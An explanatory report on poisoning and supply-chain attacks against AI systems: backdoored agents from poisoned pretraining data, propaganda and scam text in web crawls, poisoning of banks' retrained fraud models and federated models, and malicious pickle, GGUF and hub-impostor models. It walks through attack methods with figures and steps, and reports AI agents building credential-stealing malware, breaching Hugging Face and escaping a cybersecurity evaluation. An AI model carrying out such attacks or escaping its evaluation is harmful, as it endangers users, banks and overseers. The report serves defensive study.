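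Poisoning training data through advertisements does not work, although it looks easier than using comments because advertisers can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with a sealed frame from another site whose text the extraction software could not read. The few slots with readable text held automatic topic links or stray code, not anything an advertiser had written.

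### Whether the effect outlasts post-training

Two studies disagree about what happens to larger models. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text containing planted comparisons, such as claims that Citroën is better than Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the smallest model's preference rose by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points (about 40%) remained after post-training on clean conversations. The larger models learned the preference just as strongly but lost more of it in post-training, with 0.9 of 20.7 points remaining at 709 million weights and 2.6 of 19.0 at 1.3 billion.

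*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite trend for a different behaviour. Its researchers trained models from scratch with the same 0.1% poison rate and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using only clean data for post-training. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a certain kind of file path. They trained each model three times and gave it 32 tries at every request:

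| Weights in the model | Success at least once in 32 tries | Range over three training runs | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents never ran the command, and they did about as well as clean agents on ability tests.

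The studies' results differ partly because they measured success differently. Counting the best of 32 tries is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes a weak backdoor look strong. At 1.7 billion weights, the same backdoor scores 51.9% on the best of 32 tries and 10.9% on a single try. Single-try success also rises with model size, however, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the direction of the trend.

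The style of the poison also had a large effect. The figures in the table come from documents that described the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. With documents that imitated conversations, the 4-billion-weight model's success rate was 3.2% in 32 tries. Graf and colleagues' main test also used imitation conversations, but it recycled 40 questions and answers. The agent study's documents covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles. The choice of trigger mattered too, and the 4-billion-weight model reached 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of a file path.

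The most likely reason for the opposite trends is that clean data weakens a general preference more than it weakens a backdoor with a rare trigger, as suggested earlier for Draganov and colleagues' results. A larger model may be better both at learning from the clean conversations and at retaining a rare association. This explanation fits the evidence, but it is a guess until someone plants a preference and a backdoor in the same models and puts both through the same post-training. The model sizes in the two studies also overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights, far below the size of the models that banks use.

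What an outsider could do depends partly on how much poisoned data an attack needs. In the agent study, 0.1% of the training data came to about 500,000 documents. The researchers tested smaller amounts only with the rare string of symbols as the trigger, and did one training run at each rate. At 2,500 documents (0.0005%), 1.4% of requests led the agent to run the command at least once in 32 tries. That is more than the 0% without the trigger but far below 92.7%. They did not test the file-path trigger at these low rates, so nobody knows how quickly the strongest version of the attack would weaken.

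The lowest rate Graf and colleagues tried for the planted preference was 0.001% of tokens, which left an effect of 2.3 points in the largest model after post-training. That rate amounts to about 10,000 comments for that model, and if 0.13% of comments survive, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages. If the effect depends on the poisoned share of the data, as Draganov and colleagues found for opinions without a trigger, an attacker would need more than a million surviving comments in a training set as large as Olmo 3's.

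The argument therefore has a gap between getting poison through the filters and having it survive post-training. Opinions in plain prose get through filters and rewriting fairly well, but post-training weakens them in the larger models tested. The agent backdoor survived post-training, but the researchers added the poison after the text had been filtered, and the strong results needed hundreds of thousands of documents. Comment sections seem a poor way to deliver that many, but someone who runs a network of websites could publish them easily, and at least one such network exists.

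### Attempts, and what reached the training data

Several groups openly try to poison AI training data. Futurism described Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026 that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted data. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) reports that some site owners use a tool called iocaine to serve crawlers generated nonsense, mainly to make unwanted scraping unprofitable. There is no public evidence that either has damaged a model.

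The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites (unrelated to the newspaper) that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its purpose is inferred. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, who coined "LLM grooming" for it, wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The most direct evidence of such a strategy is a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living there, who said spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

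*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, checked how much of this material Common Crawl had collected. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is far more than 250 documents, but each monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion items, and a page in the archive still has to pass each developer's own filters.

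To find out what had reached an actual model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and looked at whether it completed the rest. Meta's data for that model ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not cover Pravda. It did cover older propaganda, with mixed results:

- The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
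- It did not reproduce articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites that load their text with scripts. Common Crawl had saved empty pages, for the same reason that it misses advertisements.

The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Meta's training data. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because models can learn from text without being able to recite it. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew the answers of future models, but this goes beyond its evidence. It showed that one archive contains the pages and that one model had memorised a different article, and neither finding measures how a model's answers changed.

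### Effects on released models

Most reports of "poisoned" chatbots are about web search. Many chatbots look up pages while composing an answer, so a false page can affect the answer without having been in the training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a reporter who published a made-up article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Developers don't retrain models that fast, so live search is by far the likelier explanation. The same goes for a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which appeared in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

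The dispute over the Pravda network is also mostly about search. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to the fuller breakdown that Gizmodo published, the chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time.

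A later academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from two countries, and judged that 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. About 8% of answers, including some of those, cited a Pravda site, but usually noted that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Their test was small and ran on a single day, and the rate for one chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 13.5%.

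The study attributes the citations to "data voids", topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Nearly all the Pravda citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. This convincingly explains when chatbots cite such sites, but it does not rule out deliberate manipulation, since a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. Neither study isolates the effect of training data, which would require comparing answers with search turned off.

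*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to demonstrating harm from training data. It describes a man who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program to buy cryptocurrency tokens on a trading platform. The platform had no official interface for such programs, which left a data void that scammers could fill. The program ChatGPT wrote sent the private key of his wallet to a scam address, and within 30 minutes of running it he had lost about $2,500. Security researchers found that the scammers had spread fake documentation containing the address across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use.

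Chen and colleagues then tested whether this was an isolated case. They had language models write ordinary programming requests based on the contents of known scam sites, and gave the requests to four models without web search. 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses and gave them to seven newer models released in 2025, which did so 12.9% to 47.3% of the time. These rates are higher because of how the requests were selected, so they are a poor guide to how often a typical programmer would encounter the problem.

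Since the models could not search, the addresses had to come from their weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that scam pages had contaminated the training data at scale. A model could have made up some plausible addresses that scammers happened to own, but that is unlikely to explain most of the results. It is less clear whether the scammers meant to poison AI models. Their fake documentation would also have fooled human programmers, and it may have reached the training data by accident.

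The most thorough evidence that outside text changes commercial models comes from a study of Chinese state media, though here too nobody has shown an intention to influence AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an open training set with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from these articles 3% to almost 10% of the time.

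Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion weights, on the scripted articles, then gave it standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also shifted the answers in that direction, but less. Graf and colleagues found that post-training removes most of a planted preference. Here an effect remained after post-training, in a model ten times the size of the largest they tested. However, the articles came in one concentrated block late in training, and Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before. An outsider whose 6,400 articles were scattered through a web crawl could not count on a similar effect.

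Commercial models show a matching pattern. On the study's companion site, Waight and colleagues report that human raters found answers to questions about China more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers say that each piece of their evidence has other possible explanations, but that state influence on training data best fits all of it together. The influence may be greatest in languages with little other text online. In Uyghur, state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) examined.

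There is strong evidence that outsiders have tried to poison training data, and that propaganda and scams get into it. The evidence that this material affects released models is good for scam addresses and fairly good for state media. There is no public case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a released model through the open web, though such a backdoor would be hard to discover.

### Filtering, deduplication and the choice of sources

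Because quality filters score whole pages, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately, either by removing them before training or by applying stricter filters to them. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through comments, but it would also discard forums and discussions, which contain much useful text. A developer could also compare successive crawls of a page and flag new comments. Site owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast anyone can post.

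Deduplication, which removes repeated text, works best against an attacker who publishes the same article many times. The RT article that Llama recited had many copies in Common Crawl, and DFRLab thinks this is probably why the model memorised it. But removing duplicate documents had no effect on the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation, because each comment sat on a different page and no two documents were alike. An attacker can also have a language model write thousands of versions of the same claim.

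Choosing sources is the most direct defence against a known network. For example, the developers of the multilingual model TildeOpen LLM removed websites under European Union sanctions and those of the Pravda network, and filtered the remaining Russian-language text by topic (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). They knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered for state propaganda in this way.

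A blocklist can exclude pages from listed publishers, but the same propaganda also appears on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state texts came from a known government or news site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

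For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had trained readers label 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because many were on mainstream sites. Using a language model to classify the text worked better, and the best model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean that it found every such page and raised no false alarms. Smaller models tended to flag pages that merely discussed a narrative. When filtering a whole web crawl, such false alarms would remove a good deal of honest reporting on propaganda.

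Carlini and colleagues considered accepting a claim only when many unrelated sites agree on it. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the Pravda network already has well over a hundred, and a developer would have to recognise that they are connected. The rule would also discard true information that only one site has published.

Since none of these methods can guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends also checking an agent's actions before they are carried out. However well an attacker hides the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, which other software can block or send to a person for approval. A bank could apply the same check to any payment an assistant tries to make. The check would not catch an assistant that gives staff slanted or mistaken advice, because there is no command to block.

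## Poisoning the models that banks retrain on customer data

An outsider can reach a bank's fraud model more easily than a language model trained on web text, where poisoned text has to get past a crawler, several filters and post-training. The bank records every payment its customers make and later trains the model on those records, so anyone who controls an account can add to the training data by making payments. Checks of integrity and provenance do not help, because the payments happened and nobody has altered the bank's records of them.

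The models that banks use to detect fraud and money laundering and to score loan applicants are usually far smaller than language models. A fraud model takes a few dozen facts about a payment, such as the amount and the time since the customer last paid the same account, and produces a risk score. The bank blocks or investigates payments that score above a cut-off. Criminals change their methods, so banks retrain these models often. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that researchers developed most attacks against models that stay fixed, so attacks on frequently retrained models are less well studied.

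*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, sorts data poisoning by what the attacker changes: the labels (whether a payment was fraud), the features (the facts about the payment) or whole records ("instances"). It puts attacks on models that several institutions train together in a separate group.

### How customers help to label the data

Fraud labels come from investigators and, often much later, from complaints and disputed card payments, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains. But investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, and some customers rarely read their statements, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022). A fraud that nobody notices stays in the training data as a legitimate payment.

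Even when people notice a fraud, it often takes them days. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days.

A bank retraining a credit model has to wait months to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it gets no label for applicants it turned away. Money laundering is even harder to label, because there is usually no victim to report the payment.

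A criminal can therefore influence the labels without changing them directly. A fraud small enough to escape notice is labeled "legitimate", and a genuine purchase that the criminal disputes can be labeled "fraud". A criminal can also send money between accounts they own in a pattern that resembles fraud. The bank correctly labels these payments as legitimate, but the model still learns from them that the pattern is safe. *SAGE* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning training data, notes that poison with correct labels passes inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

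### What the label and feature experiments show

Some experiments assume that the attacker can edit the labels directly. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Gallagher and colleagues swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable 10% of a trading model's examples, which increased its losses by more than 130%.

The survey also relies on a result from insurance. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, flipped 5% of the fraud labels in a set of one million claims. They report that the share of frauds the model caught fell from 88% to 47%, and that its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. The reported results are inconsistent. Given the reported false-alarm rate of 2.8%, the accuracy figure implies that about 45% of claims were fraudulent, but the reported precision of 38% (the share of flagged claims that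 were fraudulent) implies about 3.5%.

A large effect is still plausible because fraud is rare. If 2% of a million claims are fraudulent and someone flips 5% of all labels at random, 49,000 honest claims will be labelled as fraud, alongside only 19,000 that really are. Random flips can do much less damage when the classes are equally common. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the same type of model, a random forest, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on images with 20% of the labels flipped. Flipping tens of thousands of labels would take an insider or a break-in, and a customer could not do it by making payments.

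There is less evidence on feature poisoning in finance. Zeng and colleagues' main example is a 2016 study in which Alfeld and colleagues slightly altered past natural gas prices to create false spikes in a forecast. But that attack changed the input to an already trained model, so it is not poisoning in the sense used here.

### A simulated attack on a bank's fraud detectors

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested an attack that needs no access to labels. They took about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank and added mostly artificial frauds until fraud made up about 1% of the data. They trained six common types of fraud detector on the earlier transfers, then simulated the attack over the last two months of the data, retraining the detectors every one or two weeks.

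The simulated attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers, for example through malware, and could see their past payments. In the most realistic version, the attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector and trained a substitute on older transfers. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker drafts a transfer that resembles the victim's usual payments.
2. If the substitute flags it, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again.
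3. The attacker sends the transfer. If the bank's detector accepts it, the bank stores it as legitimate.
4. The bank retrains its detector on data that includes the false label, and the attacker tries larger amounts.

The attacker stole between €41,995 and €349,876 on average, depending on the detector and on how quickly the amounts rose. The attacker's successful transfers were only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. The detectors eventually caught a fraud against 54% to 91% of the victims, but often after money had been stolen. An attacker who knew everything about the detector was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

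It is unclear how much of this loss was due to poisoning, because Paladini and colleagues did not run the attack against a detector that was never retrained. The attacker planned to raise the amounts anyway, and some of the larger transfers might have succeeded without any change to the model. An accepted fraud also enters the victim's payment history, which the bank uses to calculate features such as average spending. This could make the next fraud look more normal even without retraining.

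The simulation also assumes that only the detector's alarms protect victims, so no customer complains for two months. In the card system described above, most compromised cards were blocked within ten days. That figure leaves out frauds that nobody noticed, but it suggests that real customers would interrupt many of these attacks.

### How a cut-off drifts over several months

An invented example shows how unnoticed frauds can move a model's cut-off. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and retrains its model every month on that month's records. In this model, the odds of fraud double with every extra €500 in a payment. With correct labels, the bank blocks payments above €3,000. For simplicity, retraining changes only the model's estimate of the overall fraud rate.

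Criminals now get 100 frauds through in a month without anyone reporting them. That is only 0.1% of payments, but it is a tenth of all fraud. The bank's records show 900 frauds, so the model underestimates the odds of fraud at every amount, and a payment has to be larger to reach the blocking point. If L is the number of frauds with the correct label, the new cut-off is

€3,000 + €500 × log₂(1,000 / L)

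For L = 900, this gives €3,076. The higher cut-off lets more frauds through, and some of those go unreported too. The table compares two banks. Each €10 rise in the cut-off adds 5 unreported frauds a month at the first and 15 at the second, perhaps because criminals there quickly move their payments to just below the new limit.

| Month | Unreported frauds (5 per €10) | New cut-off | Unreported frauds (15 per €10) | New cut-off |
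|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | €3,076 | 100 | €3,076 |
| 2 | 138 | €3,107 | 214 | €3,174 |
| 3 | 154 | €3,120 | 361 | €3,323 |
| 4 | 160 | €3,126 | 584 | €3,632 |

At the first bank, the cut-off settles at about €3,130. At the second, each rise in the cut-off causes a bigger one. Mislabelled payments are still less than 0.6% of the total in the fourth month, but in the fifth every fraud would pass as legitimate. Both attacks start with the same amount of poison, so a bank cannot judge the danger from the poison rate alone.

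One month of correct labels would bring this cut-off back to €3,000, because the bank trains the model from scratch each time. If a bank updates its existing model instead, some of the drift could remain. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment of this kind by Zhan and colleagues, who added a few malicious records in each round of training on artificial data. The error rate rose from 0.21% after 5 rounds to 0.73% after 10, which would have caused little alarm, and then to 30% after 15.

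### Models that several banks train together

Launderers often move money through several banks, so each bank sees only part of the trail. Banks have legal and commercial reasons not to pool their customer records. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) describes federated learning as a possible solution. Each bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back an improved model.

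The server never receives the records, so it cannot check them. A dishonest participant can train on poisoned records or invent the changes it sends. According to *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), earlier research showed that a single malicious participant can plant a backdoor that survives averaging.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values affect less. Suppose four honest banks propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a dishonest bank proposes −10. The average is −1.2, which moves the weight in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is about 0.97. Krum compares each bank's full set of changes and picks one that is close to most of the others, which takes more computation.

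These methods can also discard legitimate information. If only one bank's customers have encountered a new laundering scheme, that bank's changes will look extreme, and the median may ignore them, even though the other banks joined to learn about such schemes.

Attackers can adapt by keeping their updates within the normal range. In PoisonedFL, a 2024 attack, dishonest participants push the model in the same direction every round. Each push is weak, but the effects add up, and on five benchmarks the attack reduced models to random guessing despite defences that included the trimmed mean.

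Another experiment in the survey used real loan records from LendingClub, an American lending company. The participants held different facts about the same borrowers, and only one had the labels. Peng Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a participant without the labels could still plant a backdoor, which succeeded more than 90% of the time while the model otherwise still performed well.

### Whether anyone has done this to a bank

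There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker poisoning a bank's training data. Zeng and colleagues name none in their account of poisoning, and the experiments above are all simulations. Several used images or artificial data, and the survey argued that the method would carry over to finance. Even Paladini and colleagues, who had real transfers, had to simulate the attacker and most of the frauds.

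The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A poisoned fraud model looks much like an ordinary one that misses some fraud, and the bank believes the poisoned records are legitimate. Criminals who keep their frauds small to avoid detection may also be changing these models unintentionally.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to leave payments out of training until customers have had time to complain, since their complaints will correct many false labels. But the model will then lag behind new types of fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a compromise that combines two models, one trained on investigators' recent findings and the other on older payments whose labels have had time to arrive. The first adapts quickly, but it learns only from payments that raised an alert, so it learns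 nothing about frauds that went undetected.

Some frauds will never be reported, however long the bank waits. To find them, investigators can check a random sample of the payments that the model accepted. This is expensive. In the example above, where 100 of the 100,000 payments are unreported frauds, investigators would have to check about 1,000 payments to find one.

A bank can also keep a fixed test set of payments whose labels experts have confirmed, and run every new version of the model on it. In the example, this would expose the drift if the set included frauds just above €3,000, because the retrained model would start to accept them. But the set goes out of date as fraud changes and, like other tests, can miss a backdoor.

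Filtering the training data is less promising. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) mentions a method that removes records that reduce a model's accuracy, but one small fraud among hundreds of thousands of payments hardly changes accuracy. Paladini and colleagues tried removing unusual records and found no consistent benefit, because the attacker had designed the frauds to look normal.

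They had more success with artificial frauds, which they made by changing details of real payments, such as the recipient and the internet connection. They then trained the detector to recognise these as fraud. Against an attacker with no knowledge of the system, this cut the average loss by more than 90% for three of the six detectors. For one other detector, losses rose in some tests. The defence worked mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim, and was less effective once a fraud had got through.

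It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flags 5,000 payments a month would then wrongly flag about 5,700 to 9,100, and each one delays a customer or takes up an investigator's time.

Finally, a bank can limit how much any one customer, merchant or partner bank contributes to training. This makes an attacker use more accounts, but it also reduces what the model learns from large, honest customers. The limit would have done little against the simulated attack on the Italian bank's data, in which the attacker spread a small number of transfers across 30 victims.

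## Model files that run hostile code when loaded

A malicious model file runs the attacker's code on the computer that opens it. The model inside may work normally, since the attacker usually wants the passwords and access keys on the machine. A poisoned fraud model, or a model with a backdoor hidden in its weights, does harm only when the bank acts on its output.

Hostile code and altered weights need different checks. Hostile code runs while the model is loading, before anyone can test the model with questions. Software that scans for such code won't detect tampering in a file where only the weights have been altered.

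### How opening a pickle file can start a program

A model in a computer's memory is a collection of linked objects in the programming language Python, such as layers and settings. Developers have long saved these objects with pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone opens it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order.

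Some of these instructions fetch a Python function by name and call it. Legitimate model files need this, for example to turn stored data back into an array of weights. But pickle itself sets almost no limit on which functions a file can call. This is by design rather than a bug to be fixed, and it lets an attacker name a function that runs commands on the operating system.

Suppose an analyst at the bank downloads a pickle model that sorts customer complaints:

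1. The analyst loads the model with the line of code recommended on its page.
2. Python starts rebuilding the model, reaches the attacker's instruction and carries it out with the analyst's permissions.
3. The attacker's code copies passwords and cloud access keys and sends them to the attacker.
4. Python finishes rebuilding the model, which sorts complaints as promised.
5. The attacker uses the stolen keys to enter the bank's other systems.

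*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials, collected information about the host machine or gave an attacker remote control of it. It cites an earlier study, which reported that the rate of malicious uploads to the site rose fivefold in a year.

### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. The loading software copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file, so an attacker cannot use it to run code this way. The format does not show who made the model or whether its weights contain a backdoor.

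Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which developers publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. Many other repositories offered both pickle and a safer format, often keeping pickle for older software, so a user could still load the riskier file.

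Even a safetensors model needs other files, because the weights do not specify the calculation that uses them. For common designs, the user's software already contains that calculation, but the developer of a new design has to publish Python code with the model, along with a configuration file that points to the code. Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, runs such code only if the user sets an option called "trust_remote_code". The code can then do whatever a hostile pickle could.

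On November 24, 2026, an AI agent published a fake version of a Llama model whose configuration file led to a program that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog. The program ran first on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password online. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

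GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, can be attacked in a different way, through the chat template that a GGUF file contains alongside the weights. The template is a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads, and it can add instructions that the user never sees. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26 found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads.

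Two of the five models had a Windows trojan hidden in a part of the model file that loading software ignores. Days after publishing them, the attacker changed their templates so that the models would start each answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted and started the trojan. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan by itself. According to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The other three models targeted AI agents that can run commands, and tried to make them download and run a script.

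The title's "2400+ victims" overstates the evidence, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and many people who downloaded the models may never have run the command. But the figure covers only the five malicious GGUF models and doesn't include any hostile pickle files on the site.

Datasets can also carry hostile code. In July 2026, an attacker uploaded a dataset whose loading script and configuration ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. The attacker stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. The security company Elastic later linked the intrusion to an escape from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and wrote that the only customer content accessed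 was in five datasets.

### Impostors on model hubs

A hub identifies a model by its account and repository names. Anyone can open an account with a plausible name and copy another developer's page. In spring 2026, an account called Open-OSS did this with OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run an accompanying script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. The attack did not use the model's weights, so safetensors would not have prevented it.

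The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these figures almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. The attacker could have produced the download and like counts, so they were not reliable evidence that others had tried the model safely. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on April 24 under another account, that used the names of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it on May 7.

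An impostor can also take over a name that once belonged to a genuine developer. When a developer deletes an account, its name may become available again, while other people's software still uses that name to download the old model. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could register the abandoned name, upload a hostile model at the same address and wait for that software to download it.

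Transferring a model to a new owner creates a similar risk. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, but SC Media explains that the redirect stops if somebody re-registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same title. Users may not notice, because the old address keeps working throughout.

The researchers found abandoned account names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services on which companies run models. In a demonstration, they registered one that Google's catalogue still listed as verified, although the original account was gone, and uploaded a model containing their own code. SecurityWeek reports that deploying the model gave them access to the environment in which it ran. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's service.

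Hugging Face recommends that developers request an exact version of a model, identified by a hash, instead of whatever is currently at an address. A replacement model would have a different hash, so the request would fail. This precaution would also have protected anyone who had chosen an earlier version of the GGUF models from the altered chat templates, although the dormant trojan would still have been in the file. Requesting an exact version does not protect someone who chooses an impostor's model, because the hash will correctly identify the impostor's file.

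### Compromised AI packages

Attackers have reached more computers through the software around models than through any model file with a reliable download count. In these attacks, the attacker gains the ability to publish under the software's genuine name. One example is the 2024 compromise, mentioned earlier, of the image-recognition library Ultralytics. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the malicious releases mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

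LiteLLM, a package that lets an application switch between models from different companies, is an attractive target because it often has access to the keys for all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions. The later one ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* lists cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets among the things the malware collected. The malware also installed a backdoor. Researchers attributed the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

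The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, which they had compromised on March 19. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Trivy's developer, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but not all at once, so an attacker who still held a valid one could have used it to steal the replacements. The Trivy compromise then exposed a token that let the group publish LiteLLM releases.

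PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time they had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically. Many of those installations would have been made by automated systems, some of which installed the package repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations is probably far smaller than the number of downloads.

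LiteLLM's developers then adopted a publishing method that uses short-lived credentials, which are of little use if stolen after they expire. In October 2026, attackers compromised the package again. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens to submit and approve malicious releases. Short-lived publishing credentials do little to protect a project if an attacker can act as the person who approves its releases. *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) identifies the affected version as 1.107.0 and describes a program that stole credentials and could download further code.

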